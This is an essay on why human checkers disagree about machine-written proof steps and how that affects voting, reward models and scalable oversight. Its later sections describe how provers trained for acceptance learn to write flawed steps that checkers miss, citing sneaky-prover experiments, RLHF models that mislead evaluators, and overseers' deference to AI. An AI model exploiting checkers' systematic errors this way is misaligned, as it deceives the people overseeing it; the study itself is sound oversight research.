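| Premises | Conclusion | Are the premises true? | Does the conclusion follow? |
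|---|---|---|---|
| Armor is made of metal, and metal conducts electricity | Armor conducts electricity | yes | yes |
| Armor is made of metal, and metal conducts heat | Armor conducts electricity | yes | no |
| Armor is made of wood, and wood conducts electricity | Armor conducts electricity | no | yes |
| Armor is made of wood, and wood conducts heat | Armor conducts electricity | no | no |

The step about heat is the easiest to get wrong, since all three of its sentences are true and about the same subject. In BaRDa, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 58% of the steps in which every sentence was true but the conclusion didn't follow, and a small version of GPT-3 accepted 90%. Psychologists have long known of a similar tendency in people, called *belief bias*, to accept invalid arguments more often when they believe the conclusion.

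If a step's premises are true and its conclusion is false, the conclusion can't follow from them. Entailer's workers could use this test because they knew that all the conclusions were false. But the test doesn't help when a premise is false too. For example, the argument that a rabbit has six legs is good reasoning from a false premise.

General statements make the two questions harder to separate. Entailer once produced a proof step concluding that seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit. Both premises are true in the everyday sense, which is all the workers' instructions required, but the conclusion is false because a strawberry's seeds are on the outside. A checker who has never seen a strawberry might well accept the step, while one who has will remember that "often" allows exceptions and may believe she rejected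 the step on logic alone.

In RDTE, each premise gets its own truth score, which also affects the verdict on the step. For the science questions, an otherwise perfect step with one untrue premise gets a 3 and fails. "A magnet can pick up wooden objects, a pencil is made of wood, so a magnet can pick up pencils" is valid in BaRDa but would be insufficient in RDTE. Weir and colleagues didn't score truth for their other questions, which concern Wikipedia facts that annotators can't be expected to know, such as an actor's birth year. The 27% of steps rated sufficient therefore includes some verdicts that depend on the truth of the premises and some that don't.

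For checking a proof, it seems better to ask separately whether a step's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them. A single verdict has some justification, because a step with a false premise gives no reason to believe its conclusion. But every premise is either a leaf, which someone has to check anyway, or the conclusion of an earlier step. And if a checker rejects the magnet step, a prover that sees only the rejection may try to repair the inference, which was fine, and leave the false claim about wooden objects unchanged.

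### Steps that come after a mistake

The same confusion occurs in arithmetic. Suppose a program has to work out (3 + 5) × 2 and writes:

- Step 1: 3 + 5 = 9
- Step 2: 9 × 2 = 18

Step 1 is wrong. Step 2 follows from step 1 and its multiplication is correct, but the right answer is 16. Researchers have dealt with steps like step 2 in three ways.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, compared the value of the expression after each step with its true value. Step 2 leaves 18 instead of 16, so this method labels it incorrect. They also had a language model judge each step, and kept only the steps on which the two methods agreed. If the model had judged step 2 by itself and approved it, they would have dropped the step from the data.

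Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by labeling each solution only up to its first incorrect step. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, counted a step as sound if the evidence or the preceding steps supported it. Under that rule, step 2 would be sound.

Each of the three choices suits some purpose. Comparing values finds every line that a reader shouldn't rely on, and judging a step against the preceding ones finds the line that needs repair. But if the instructions don't specify which one to use, two checkers who are both good at arithmetic will give step 2 different labels. A written rule is enough to settle this, because the checkers agree on the numbers.

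### Agreement with strict rules about evidence

Chu and colleagues report much higher agreement on steps than Weir and colleagues do. They had three language models answer questions that require combining several passages, such as which of two films has the director born first. Six annotators judged the steps of 2,598 answers, two to each answer. The rules left annotators little discretion. Every fact had to come from the passages or from earlier steps, general knowledge was allowed only for understanding the text, and one unsupported claim made the whole step unsound.

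Alpha was 0.73 for whether a step was sound, and raw agreement was at least 95%. As with the two checkers whose kappa was 0.38, raw agreement is high mostly because everyone accepts most steps. One can use alpha to estimate how often the annotators agreed that a step was unsound. If a share p of all verdicts is "unsound", the two annotators disagree on about 0.27 × 2p(1 − p) of the steps. These figures allow p to be at most about a tenth. Even with these rules, for p in that range, both annotators rejected only 57% to 60% of the steps that at least one of them rejected.

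A third annotator had to settle at least one disagreement in 823 of the answers (32%). These include disagreements about other matters, such as whether the reasoning addressed the question.

Chu and colleagues had also removed many of the hard cases beforehand. Two other people screened 1,300 questions and disagreed on 9% of them. The researchers excluded 434, including 155 because the question was ambiguous or badly posed and 165 because the passages lacked a link that the answer needed. The alpha of 0.73 therefore applies to material with much of the ambiguity and many of the gaps removed.

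Such selection is common. Entailer's developers dropped steps without a majority, Clark and colleagues kept those with the most agreement, and Zhao and colleagues kept those on which two methods matched. This makes sense for training or testing a program, which requires reliable labels. Someone checking a real proof can't skip the steps that people find hard, and so should expect less agreement than these datasets suggest.

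Agreement can be even higher for judgments of whole solutions. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026), two people labeled 50 machine-written solutions as correct or not fully correct. They gave the same label to 48, with a kappa of 0.92. The tasks included competition mathematics and graduate-level science, where a formula's correctness does not depend on who judges it. It is also easier to agree that a solution has a fault somewhere than to agree on which step contains it.

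### Disagreement among mathematicians

Mathematicians agree with each other more than most annotators do, but not completely, even though they share a training and exact definitions and so would be expected to have the least need for written rules.

de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, took sentences from research papers in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and paired them with hypotheses. They were looking for inferences that most mathematicians would find immediate. For 89 pairs whose hypotheses GPT-4 had written, the mathematicians on the team agreed with each other on 80, or 90%.

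Some of the difficult pairs in their wider collection raise problems familiar from ordinary language. One premise is that some axioms "resemble" those for a certain structure, and the hypothesis is that they are the axioms for that structure. A person who takes "resemble" to mean "are almost the same as" may choose entailment, and one who takes it to imply "but are not the same as" may choose contradiction. Names can also be misleading. A "skew monoidal category" is not a monoidal category, so a reader can't assume that a longer name stands for a special case of the shorter one. These disagreements are about the wording around the mathematics, and rewriting the sentences or defining a term would probably end them. De Paiva and colleagues discarded pairs that their mathematicians found controversial.

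Even the steps of school-level solutions don't always fit "correct" or "incorrect". Lightman and colleagues let their labelers mark such steps as neutral, which saved the researchers from writing a rule for every doubtful case. But whoever uses the labels still has to decide whether to count the neutral steps as correct or incorrect.

The disagreement reported in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, a 2013 study by Matthew Inglis and three colleagues, is harder to explain by wording. They asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted the argument didn't change their minds when shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

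If the mathematicians who accepted the proof had overlooked the flaw, many should have changed their verdicts on seeing it. It seems more likely that they understood the objection but didn't think it serious enough to make the proof invalid. The study covers one argument, which the researchers may have chosen because it was likely to divide people, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But these were experts judging a short proof in an elementary part of their own subject. A rulebook could have specified how much detail a valid proof needs, but the pure and applied mathematicians would first have had to agree on that standard.

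## How split verdicts on steps affect the verdict on a whole proof

A checker accepts a proof only if she accepts every step, so small splits over single steps can add up to a large split over the proof. The size of that split depends partly on whether the same checkers object each time. I assume for now that the prover is honest, meaning it tries to write a correct proof and doesn't choose its wording to get past the checkers.

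### Ten steps with 90% acceptance each

Suppose a proof has ten steps and 90% of checkers accept each one. If checkers who reject one step are no more likely than others to reject another, then 0.9¹⁰ of them, about 35%, accept the whole proof. Two random checkers then agree about the proof with probability 0.35² + 0.65², or about 55%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. If instead the same 10% of checkers reject every step, 90% accept the proof and two random checkers agree 82% of the time.

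| | Rejections fall independently | The same tenth rejects every step |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers who accept a given step | 90% | 90% |
| Two checkers agree on a given step | 82% | 82% |
| Checkers who accept the whole proof | 35% | 90% |
| Two checkers agree on the whole proof | 55% | 82% |
| Checkers who reject both of two given steps | 1% | 10% |
| Checkers who reject exactly one step | 39% | none |

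The first two rows are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell which case holds from agreement on single steps, which is what they usually report. They would need to have the same people judge many steps and record who gave which verdict. If people who reject one step reject other steps far more than 10% of the time, strictness is the more likely explanation. It helps to use steps from different proofs, because a person may reject two steps of one proof over the same vague word. Asking the same people to judge the steps again would also separate slips from lasting objections.

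Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Chew and colleagues' estimate of how much VariErr's annotators differed in strictness gives a rough idea of where. Suppose checkers differ that much, a typical one accepts 90% of steps, and each person's verdicts are otherwise independent. Checkers then accept each step 86% of the time on average, and about 37% of them accept all ten steps. With the same average, 22% would accept all ten if everyone were equally strict, and 86% would if the same 14% of people rejected every step. The estimate comes from four people judging reasons rather than proof steps, so the 37% figure is only an illustration.

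The same compounding helps explain why Chu and colleagues needed a third annotator for almost a third of the answers, despite raw agreement of at least 95%. If an answer has five steps and two people agree on each with probability 0.95, they disagree on at least one step in 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of answers, not counting disputes about anything else.

### Voting by step and voting by proof

With several checkers, the result also depends on what they vote on. Suppose three checkers judge a three-step proof and each rejects a different step:

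| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Checker B | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Checker C | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | accept | reject |

Every step passes two to one, but nobody accepts the proof. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars first noticed in courts where several judges rule on connected questions, such as whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. In an example from List and Pettit (2002), *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, which has the same pattern as the table, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three vote against buying it.

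List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No way of combining yes-or-no judgments on connected questions can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it lets people hold any consistent set of views, counts everyone equally and treats every question alike. A panel of checkers can avoid the problem by treating the questions differently. It can vote on each step and accept the proof if every step passes, or vote once on the whole proof and ignore the majorities on the steps.

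If ten checkers each reject a different step of the ten-step proof, each step is accepted by 90% of them, but nobody accepts the whole proof. So if we know only that 90% of checkers accept each step, the share who accept the whole proof could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated when the two methods come apart. Suppose that all k steps are sound, and that each checker is right about each step with probability p, independently of the other steps and the other checkers. A checker accepts the whole proof with probability pᵏ. If that is below one half, a large enough panel that votes by proof will almost certainly reject a sound proof. To avoid this, p must exceed the k-th root of 0.5, which is 71% for two steps, 79% for three and 93% for ten. Checkers who are right 90% of the time are therefore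 not good enough for ten steps, and adding more of them makes things worse:

| Checkers | Sound proof accepted, voting by step | Sound proof accepted, voting by proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 75% | 28% |
| 5 | 92% | 23% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 15% |

Voting by step does so well because a majority outvotes each mistake on the step where it occurs. When checkers vote on the whole proof, the proof loses the vote of any checker who makes a mistake on one step.

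Voting by proof is better at stopping bad proofs. If one of the ten steps is invalid and checkers are still right 90% of the time on each step, a panel of five accepts the proof 0.8% of the time when it votes by step and 0.05% when it votes by proof. But this is mostly because voting by proof rejects so many proofs, including 77% of sound ones. Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument* compares the methods for a university department that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. Voting on the parts was always at least as likely as voting on the conclusion to reach the right answer for the right reasons. If only the answer matters, voting on the conclusion can do better when the voters are few, not very competent, and judging candidates who mostly fall short. A good prover's steps mostly hold, which favors voting by step. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012)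 reached a similar conclusion with a more general model.

These results depend on each person's verdicts on different steps being independent. List points out that the gap between the methods shrinks as the verdicts become more closely linked, and disappears if a person who is right about one step is right about all of them. When the same tenth of people reject every step, a panel of five accepts the proof 99% of the time by either method.

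Some evidence from real votes suggests that the majorities on connected questions can be made up of different people. List cites a study of three environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot, in which fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had voted with the winning side on all three.

Voting by step also treats every minority objection as a slip, a weakness the arithmetic doesn't account for. In the three-step example, one checker may have noticed that "cannot" has two meanings, another that an exemption is missing, and the third that two sentences concern different managers. All three could be right. It would be sensible to show each objection to the other checkers before they vote, since people often recognize a slip or a gap once someone points it out.

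A proof can fail even when the checkers unanimously approve every step. Chu and colleagues found 145 answers, about 7% of those whose steps were all sound, in which the reasoning failed to address the question or to establish the answer given. In one, the model correctly showed that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, then named *Please Give* as the film whose director was born first. The checkers therefore also need to vote on whether the last line of the proof answers the question.

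### When more checkers help

The usual argument for adding checkers is the *jury theorem*, which Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that the question has a correct answer, that each checker has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that the checkers judge independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of checkers and approaches 100%. If each checker is right 70% of the time, a panel of five is right 84% of the time and a panel of eleven 92%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a panel of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single checker.

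According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the independence condition rarely holds, even when voters never speak to each other, because they see the same evidence, share a language and its concepts, and may all be working in the same heat or noise. Checkers who read the same misleading sentence will tend to make the same mistake.

A more realistic version of the theorem allows for misleading cases. Suppose checkers are right 95% of the time on nine steps out of ten, but only 30% of the time on the remaining one, which contains a trap like the test for a rare disease. On average, one checker judges 88.5% of steps correctly, and a very large panel judges about 90% correctly. Adding people corrects individual slips but not the mistake that most of them make on the trap, so a very large panel will almost certainly give the wrong verdict on any proof that contains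 one.

The conditions fail in different ways depending on why checkers disagree:

| Cause of the split | Condition that fails | What a larger panel finds |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | none | the correct verdict |
| A fallacy most people share | better than chance | the mistake, more reliably |
| Ambiguity | a single correct answer | the more popular reading |
| Differing strictness | a single correct answer, unless the rules set a standard | the standard of the middle checker |

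The Encyclopedia notes that an ambiguous question has ambiguous standards of correctness, and that the theorem still applies once someone resolves the ambiguity. As long as "cannot" in the van proof has two readings, a 700 to 300 vote only shows how people read the word. Once the prover rewrites the sentence to remove the ambiguity, the same thousand people could settle whether the step follows.

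A rule can also supply a correct answer where people differ in strictness, but people may then fail to apply it competently. Take the earlier model, in which people's cut-offs run evenly from 0.70 to 1.00, and suppose the instructions require a strength of 0.90. A step with a strength of 0.87 should fail. If people ignore the instructions and keep their own cut-offs, 57% will accept it, and a larger panel will accept it more reliably. Training people to apply the rule might help, but adding more people won't.

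Vagueness is harder to place in the table because philosophers disagree about it. On Williamson's view, step 1 of the van proof has a correct answer, but we have no reason to think people do better than chance at finding it near the limit. On Fine's view, "The van is heavy" is neither true nor false, so a majority can't be right about it.

### What a model learns from split verdicts

Developers seldom have people check every output of a system. They usually train a *reward model* to predict human verdicts, then train the system to get high scores from that model. What the reward model learns from split verdicts depends on the cause of the split.

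Random errors mostly average out, but this takes more verdicts. If checkers reverse the right verdict on a share e of steps, the gap between the acceptance rates of good and bad steps shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, and measuring it equally well takes very roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many verdicts. That is about 1.6 times as many if e is 10%, and 6 times as many if it is 30%. Verdicts on whole proofs are much less informative than verdicts on steps. With 10% errors, checkers accept a sound ten-step proof 35% of the time and one with a single invalid step 4% of the time, a gap of 31 points, compared with 80 points for a single step. In some simulations, even a little random error made reward models much worse, so it can do more harm in practice than these figures suggest.

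Differing strictness doesn't average out in the same way, because there is no hidden correct verdict for the average to approach. Suppose each step gets one verdict from one random checker. Steps of equal strength will then have opposite labels, and nothing in the model's input will explain the difference. The model therefore learns the share of people who accept such steps, or just the majority's verdict, and either one reflects the standard of the pool. If the developers later hire stricter checkers, the standard rises even if the instructions stay the same.

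Most of the evidence on disagreement in training data comes from *human feedback*, in which people compare or rate a language model's answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and annotation error alone explained less than a quarter of those disagreements. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on combined labels rewards a model for a decisive choice as much when people are divided as when they agree. Many public datasets have only one annotator per example or publish only the combined label, so nobody can check them for disagreement.

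Xu and colleagues go further and argue that preserving disagreement is a goal in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values. This makes sense for questions such as whether an answer should be brief or warm, but it is less convincing for proof steps, where at least some disagreement comes from people being wrong about whether a step follows.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the standard method's assumption that combining annotators' answers recovers a true signal when they disagree. Some answers express a stable view, some a weak one that depends on the context, and some no view at all. A checker who has to choose between "follows" and "doesn't follow" for a borderline step may have no view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that how developers handle disagreement can change the trained model's behavior, so combining the labels is a substantive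 choice.

One technical response is to have the reward model predict a distribution of ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains that when two annotators prefer the same answer, but one rates the rejected answer "normal" and the other rates it "bad", a model that predicts a single number has to average the ratings. A model that predicts a distribution can keep both. It would still need other information to tell an annotator's mistake from a stricter standard.

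Experts also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate eight qualities on five-point scales. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third stressed cultural background.

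For one quality, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues call structured disagreement worse than chance. A negative alpha can come from raters contradicting each other, but also from constant differences in strictness. If the three psychiatrists always gave 2, 3 and 5, whatever the answer, two ratings of the same answer would always differ. Two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would match a third of the time, because they would come from the same psychiatrist. The observed disagreement would then be 1.5 times the expected one, and alpha would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average would remove this kind of disagreement, but not the kind they described in the interviews. Three raters are too few to tell how common either kind is among psychiatrists in general.

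### Four policies for a split step

A panel that divides over a step can reject it, ask the prover for a finer step, pass it with a recorded probability, or refer it to an expert. No single policy suits every split, so it helps to ask those who rejected the step why.

| Policy | Works best for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | uses where a bad proof does great harm | loses many sound proofs |
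| Ask for a finer step | ambiguity and missing premises | can hide weak support |
| Pass with a recorded probability | vagueness and differing strictness | the number is easy to misread |
| Refer to an expert | missing specialist knowledge | costs a lot, and experts also disagree |

Rejecting disputed steps is simple and rarely lets an invalid step through. Suppose a panel of five rejects any step that draws two or more objections, and each checker is independently right 90% of the time. An invalid step would then pass less than once in 2,000 times, compared with about once in 117 under majority vote. But the panel would accept only 43% of sound ten-step proofs, or 0.5% if a single objection were enough to reject a step. An honest prover could try again, but it would be rewriting valid steps because of checkers' mistakes.

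*Asking for a finer step* makes the prover supply missing information, such as a weight limit for "heavy" or the fact that the bakery has no exemption. But splitting a step can also make it easier to accept without adding support. Suppose half of the checkers accept a step of strength 0.85, and the prover breaks it into four steps of strength 0.96 each. The overall support is no stronger, since 0.96⁴ is about 0.85, but under the same cut-offs 87% of checkers now accept each small step. The sorites paradox splits an inference this way into thousands of steps. The prover should therefore have to add information when it splits a step, and someone should still judge the original inference as a whole.

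*Passing the step with a recorded probability* keeps the doubt visible to whoever uses the proof. *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, by Rabinowicz and Bovens, considers a related form of step-by-step voting that takes into account the size of each majority. But the share of checkers who accept a step isn't the probability that the step is right. Suppose a step has an even chance of being valid before anyone votes, and four of five checkers accept it. If each checker is independently right 90% of the time and the one rejection is a slip, the odds that the step is valid are 9³, or 729 to 1. If the fifth checker read the sentence differently, the vote only suggests that a fair number of other readers will too. Multiplying the shares for ten steps, each accepted by 90% of checkers, gives 35%, which is also wrong if the same people objected each time.

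Recording each vote and the reasons for it is therefore better than recording a single number. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A proof could include its dissents in the same way, so that a reader who cares about exemptions could see that one checker had worried about them.

*Referring the step to an expert* is right when the split comes from knowledge that some checkers lack. A chemist can say whether a formula and a name stand for the same compound, and a traffic lawyer can say what "heavy" covers in a closure order. Referring every split would take a lot of the expert's time. With five checkers who each accept a sound step 90% of the time, at least one will dissent on about 41% of the steps, so a ten-step proof would send about four to the expert. An expert also can't resolve a difference in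 standards. If the panel had referred a disputed answer about self-harm to one of Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists, it would have received a clear verdict, but another of the three might have given the opposite one.

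## Borderline steps when the prover is rewarded for being accepted

An honest prover makes bad steps by accident, so checkers catch some and miss others. If developers train a prover on the checkers' verdicts, or keep only the proofs that pass, the bad steps that remain will mostly be ones that checkers miss. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

### The selection argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

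1. Checkers accept some steps whose premises give too little support.
2. The text of a step partly predicts whether checkers will accept it.
3. Developers select or train the prover for acceptance.
4. Therefore, accepted proofs come to contain more insufficient steps than an honest prover would write.

The argument also needs the unstated premise that, for some claims, an unsound proof that passes is easier to find than a sound one. False claims are the obvious case, since they have no valid proof from true premises. Selecting for acceptance favors good steps too, because checkers accept them more often, so if sound proofs were always easy to find, a prover trained for acceptance might write mostly sound proofs.

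Selection can do a lot of harm without any skill on the prover's part. Suppose checkers accept a sound proof 90% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, and the prover can submit up to 20 different proofs of each claim. The chance that at least one of 20 bad proofs passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If half the claims are false, and the prover has only bad proofs of those and sound proofs of the rest, the results are:

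| | One attempt | Up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 90% | nearly 100% |
| False claims accepted | 5% | 64% |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 5% | 39% |

This assumes that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being accepted. If the checkers instead find 5% of false claims believable and the other 95% absurd, whatever the proof, further attempts don't help.

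Repeated attempts also produce rejections that someone could notice. Premise 2 matters because it allows the selection to happen before anyone sees a proof. Suppose that one bad draft in ten has a 40% chance of passing and the others have about a 1% chance, so the average is still about 5%. A program that can recognize the drafts with a 40% chance will find at least one among 20 drafts 88% of the time. If it submits only that draft, the proof passes about 35% of the time overall, and the checkers never see the other 19. If every bad draft had the same 5% chance, choosing among them would make no difference.

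In training, a reward model chooses among far more than 20 drafts, and each round makes the prover more likely to write drafts that score well.

### How well the premises hold

The results from Heit and Rotello's students and from workers who judged proof steps by brief instructions are good evidence that people accept insufficient steps. But whether a borderline step is insufficient depends on the standard. Under the RDTE rules, a checker who accepts the step from the van's weight to "The van is a heavy vehicle" has missed a gap. Without such a rule, nobody can count the insufficient steps in a proof.

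Premise 2 also seems likely to hold. Models trained on annotators' votes predict fairly well which sentence pairs will divide people, and some predict individual annotators' labels. These results are for sentence pairs, not proof steps, but selection only requires better-than-chance prediction.

Premise 3 is true by design if developers train on the oversight signal. If they use the signal only to accept or reject finished proofs, selection comes only from repeated attempts, which they can count and limit.

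### Training a prover against a checker

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on grade-school math problems. The prover was a large language model, and the verifier was a much smaller one that scored how likely a solution was to be correct. In each round, they trained the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that it scored highly.

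They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is close to premise 3. They stopped each round when fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct, by which point the prover could score highly while usually being wrong. Later rounds generally took longer to reach that point because the verifier had trained on the earlier failures. This is encouraging, but they could train the verifier this way only because they had the right answer to every problem.

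Kirchner and colleagues also gave people up to 45 seconds to check each solution. In the main study, 75 contractors gave nearly 16,000 judgments. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the untrained prover, which solved fewer problems. Solutions from a prover trained only for correct answers were harder to judge. OpenAI's *Prover verifier games improve legibility* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions.

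The results for incorrect solutions are less reliable. People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round, but the ten people in this pilot saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the drop. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The pilot also found no significant change in people's accuracy on solutions from the prover rewarded for the score alone.

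One result favors checking in small pieces, at least when GPT-4 is the checker. GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The flaws took up less of each solution, but GPT-4 could still find them by checking piece by piece.

The prover trained for checkability got about 60% of answers correct, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss by using a separate model to rewrite solutions. The rewriting model kept the original answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, against 57.0% for the original model and 22.3% for a prover trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs. Kim and Lee's reward penalises a convincing rewrite when the original answer is wrong, so it also requires an answer key. They did not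 test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) has stronger evidence about people. After a model went through RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training against a reward model), people's error rate in evaluating its programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the model had not become better at the task. People also became more likely to accept wrong answers to questions. When the researchers trained the model with a different reward, its wrong answers misled people far less often and more of its answers were correct. So the misleading effect depended on flaws in the reward, and human approval is a flawed reward wherever premise 1 holds. The study covered programs and answers to questions, and people may find one short step easier or harder to judge.

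### Checkers who expect the prover to be right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied checkers who know that the system is usually right. They first examined transcripts from a 2022 oversight experiment led by Samuel Bowman, in which people working with a model had outscored both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy can outscore both people alone and the model alone even if nobody detects an error in the model's reasoning.

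In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the model alone, and people who also saw an argument for each option were right 73% of the time.

The main experiment had 106 freelancers in Britain, each with 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants:

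- gave their initial confidence in each option;
- read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always;
- revised their confidence;
- researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final confidence.

Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 had been right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

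People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. The research questions were also mediocre. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions about problems GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

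The judges were lay people assessing whole answers on specialist subjects, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias may not carry over to easier judgments or stronger methods. The bias should matter less when people judge a single step with its premises in view. But nobody had trained GPT-4 to win these particular people's approval, so its wrong answers were more like an honest prover's mistakes than errors selected because people accept them.

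The experiment also gives a reason not to measure checkers by accuracy alone. If 98% of a prover's steps are sound, a checker who accepts every step without reading it is right 98% of the time. Mixing in steps known to be bad would reveal such checkers, as ChaosNLI's easy pairs revealed careless annotators. Hiding the prover's track record might also make checkers less likely to defer to the prover.

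### What the research on persuasion adds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people when that is the goal. Their June preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, since revised with a follow-up, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the attitude studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a human or an AI system. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the proposals themselves, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another study, professional fundraisers raised the average amount people donated from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

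Checking a step is very different from deciding whether to support a policy or give to a charity. Those decisions usually have no correct answer, and the participants' job was not to look for mistakes. Conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a checker reads a few fixed sentences. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though a checker needs to stay persuaded only until someone records the verdict.

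The finding most relevant to proofs is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. These people weren't trying to catch errors, but the result suggests that readers don't routinely notice false statements.

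### Random and systematic error

An error is *random* if the same checker, or another one, would probably get the step right on another try. It is *systematic* if the same kind of step misleads most checkers every time. A prover's developers can do little to exploit random errors, because nothing in the text predicts them. But selecting for acceptance favors steps that cause systematic errors, and adding checkers doesn't remove these errors.

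Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad steps. The checkers might make these mistakes independently, or they might all accept the same 10% and reject the rest.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| One checker accepts a bad step | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of five accepts a bad step | 0.9% | 10% |
| A majority of five accepts at least one of 20 bad steps | 16% | 88% |

With eleven checkers, the 16% falls to 0.6% and the 88% stays the same. A study that measured only individual checkers' error rates would report 10% in both cases.

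Geoffrey Irving, in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched how one might state the problem formally. He models the human as a random answerer,

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Asked the same question twice, H may answer differently. M is a procedure that consults H, for example by asking about the simplest claims at the bottom of an argument. The claim one wants to defend is that M(H), the procedure run with real people, is safe. M can overcome random errors by asking enough times, but to get around systematic errors it has to ask different questions.

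Irving thinks this requires a lot of M, so he adds an assumption about people. H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and nobody knows which ones. A debate in which Alice argues that a claim is true can allow for these errors by letting her opponent, Bob, overrule the human answer on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If both have unlimited computation, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any ε of the questions.

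Irving points out that a poor choice of μ, the distribution of questions, can make the assumption useless. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the steps they would ordinarily meet. A prover trained for acceptance could write a ten-step proof using only steps from that 1%. The assumption would still be true, but people would misjudge every step. Developers can avoid this by sampling the questions that trained systems actually produce, but they then need evidence that people are reliable on these unusual questions, and new evidence whenever further training changes the questions.

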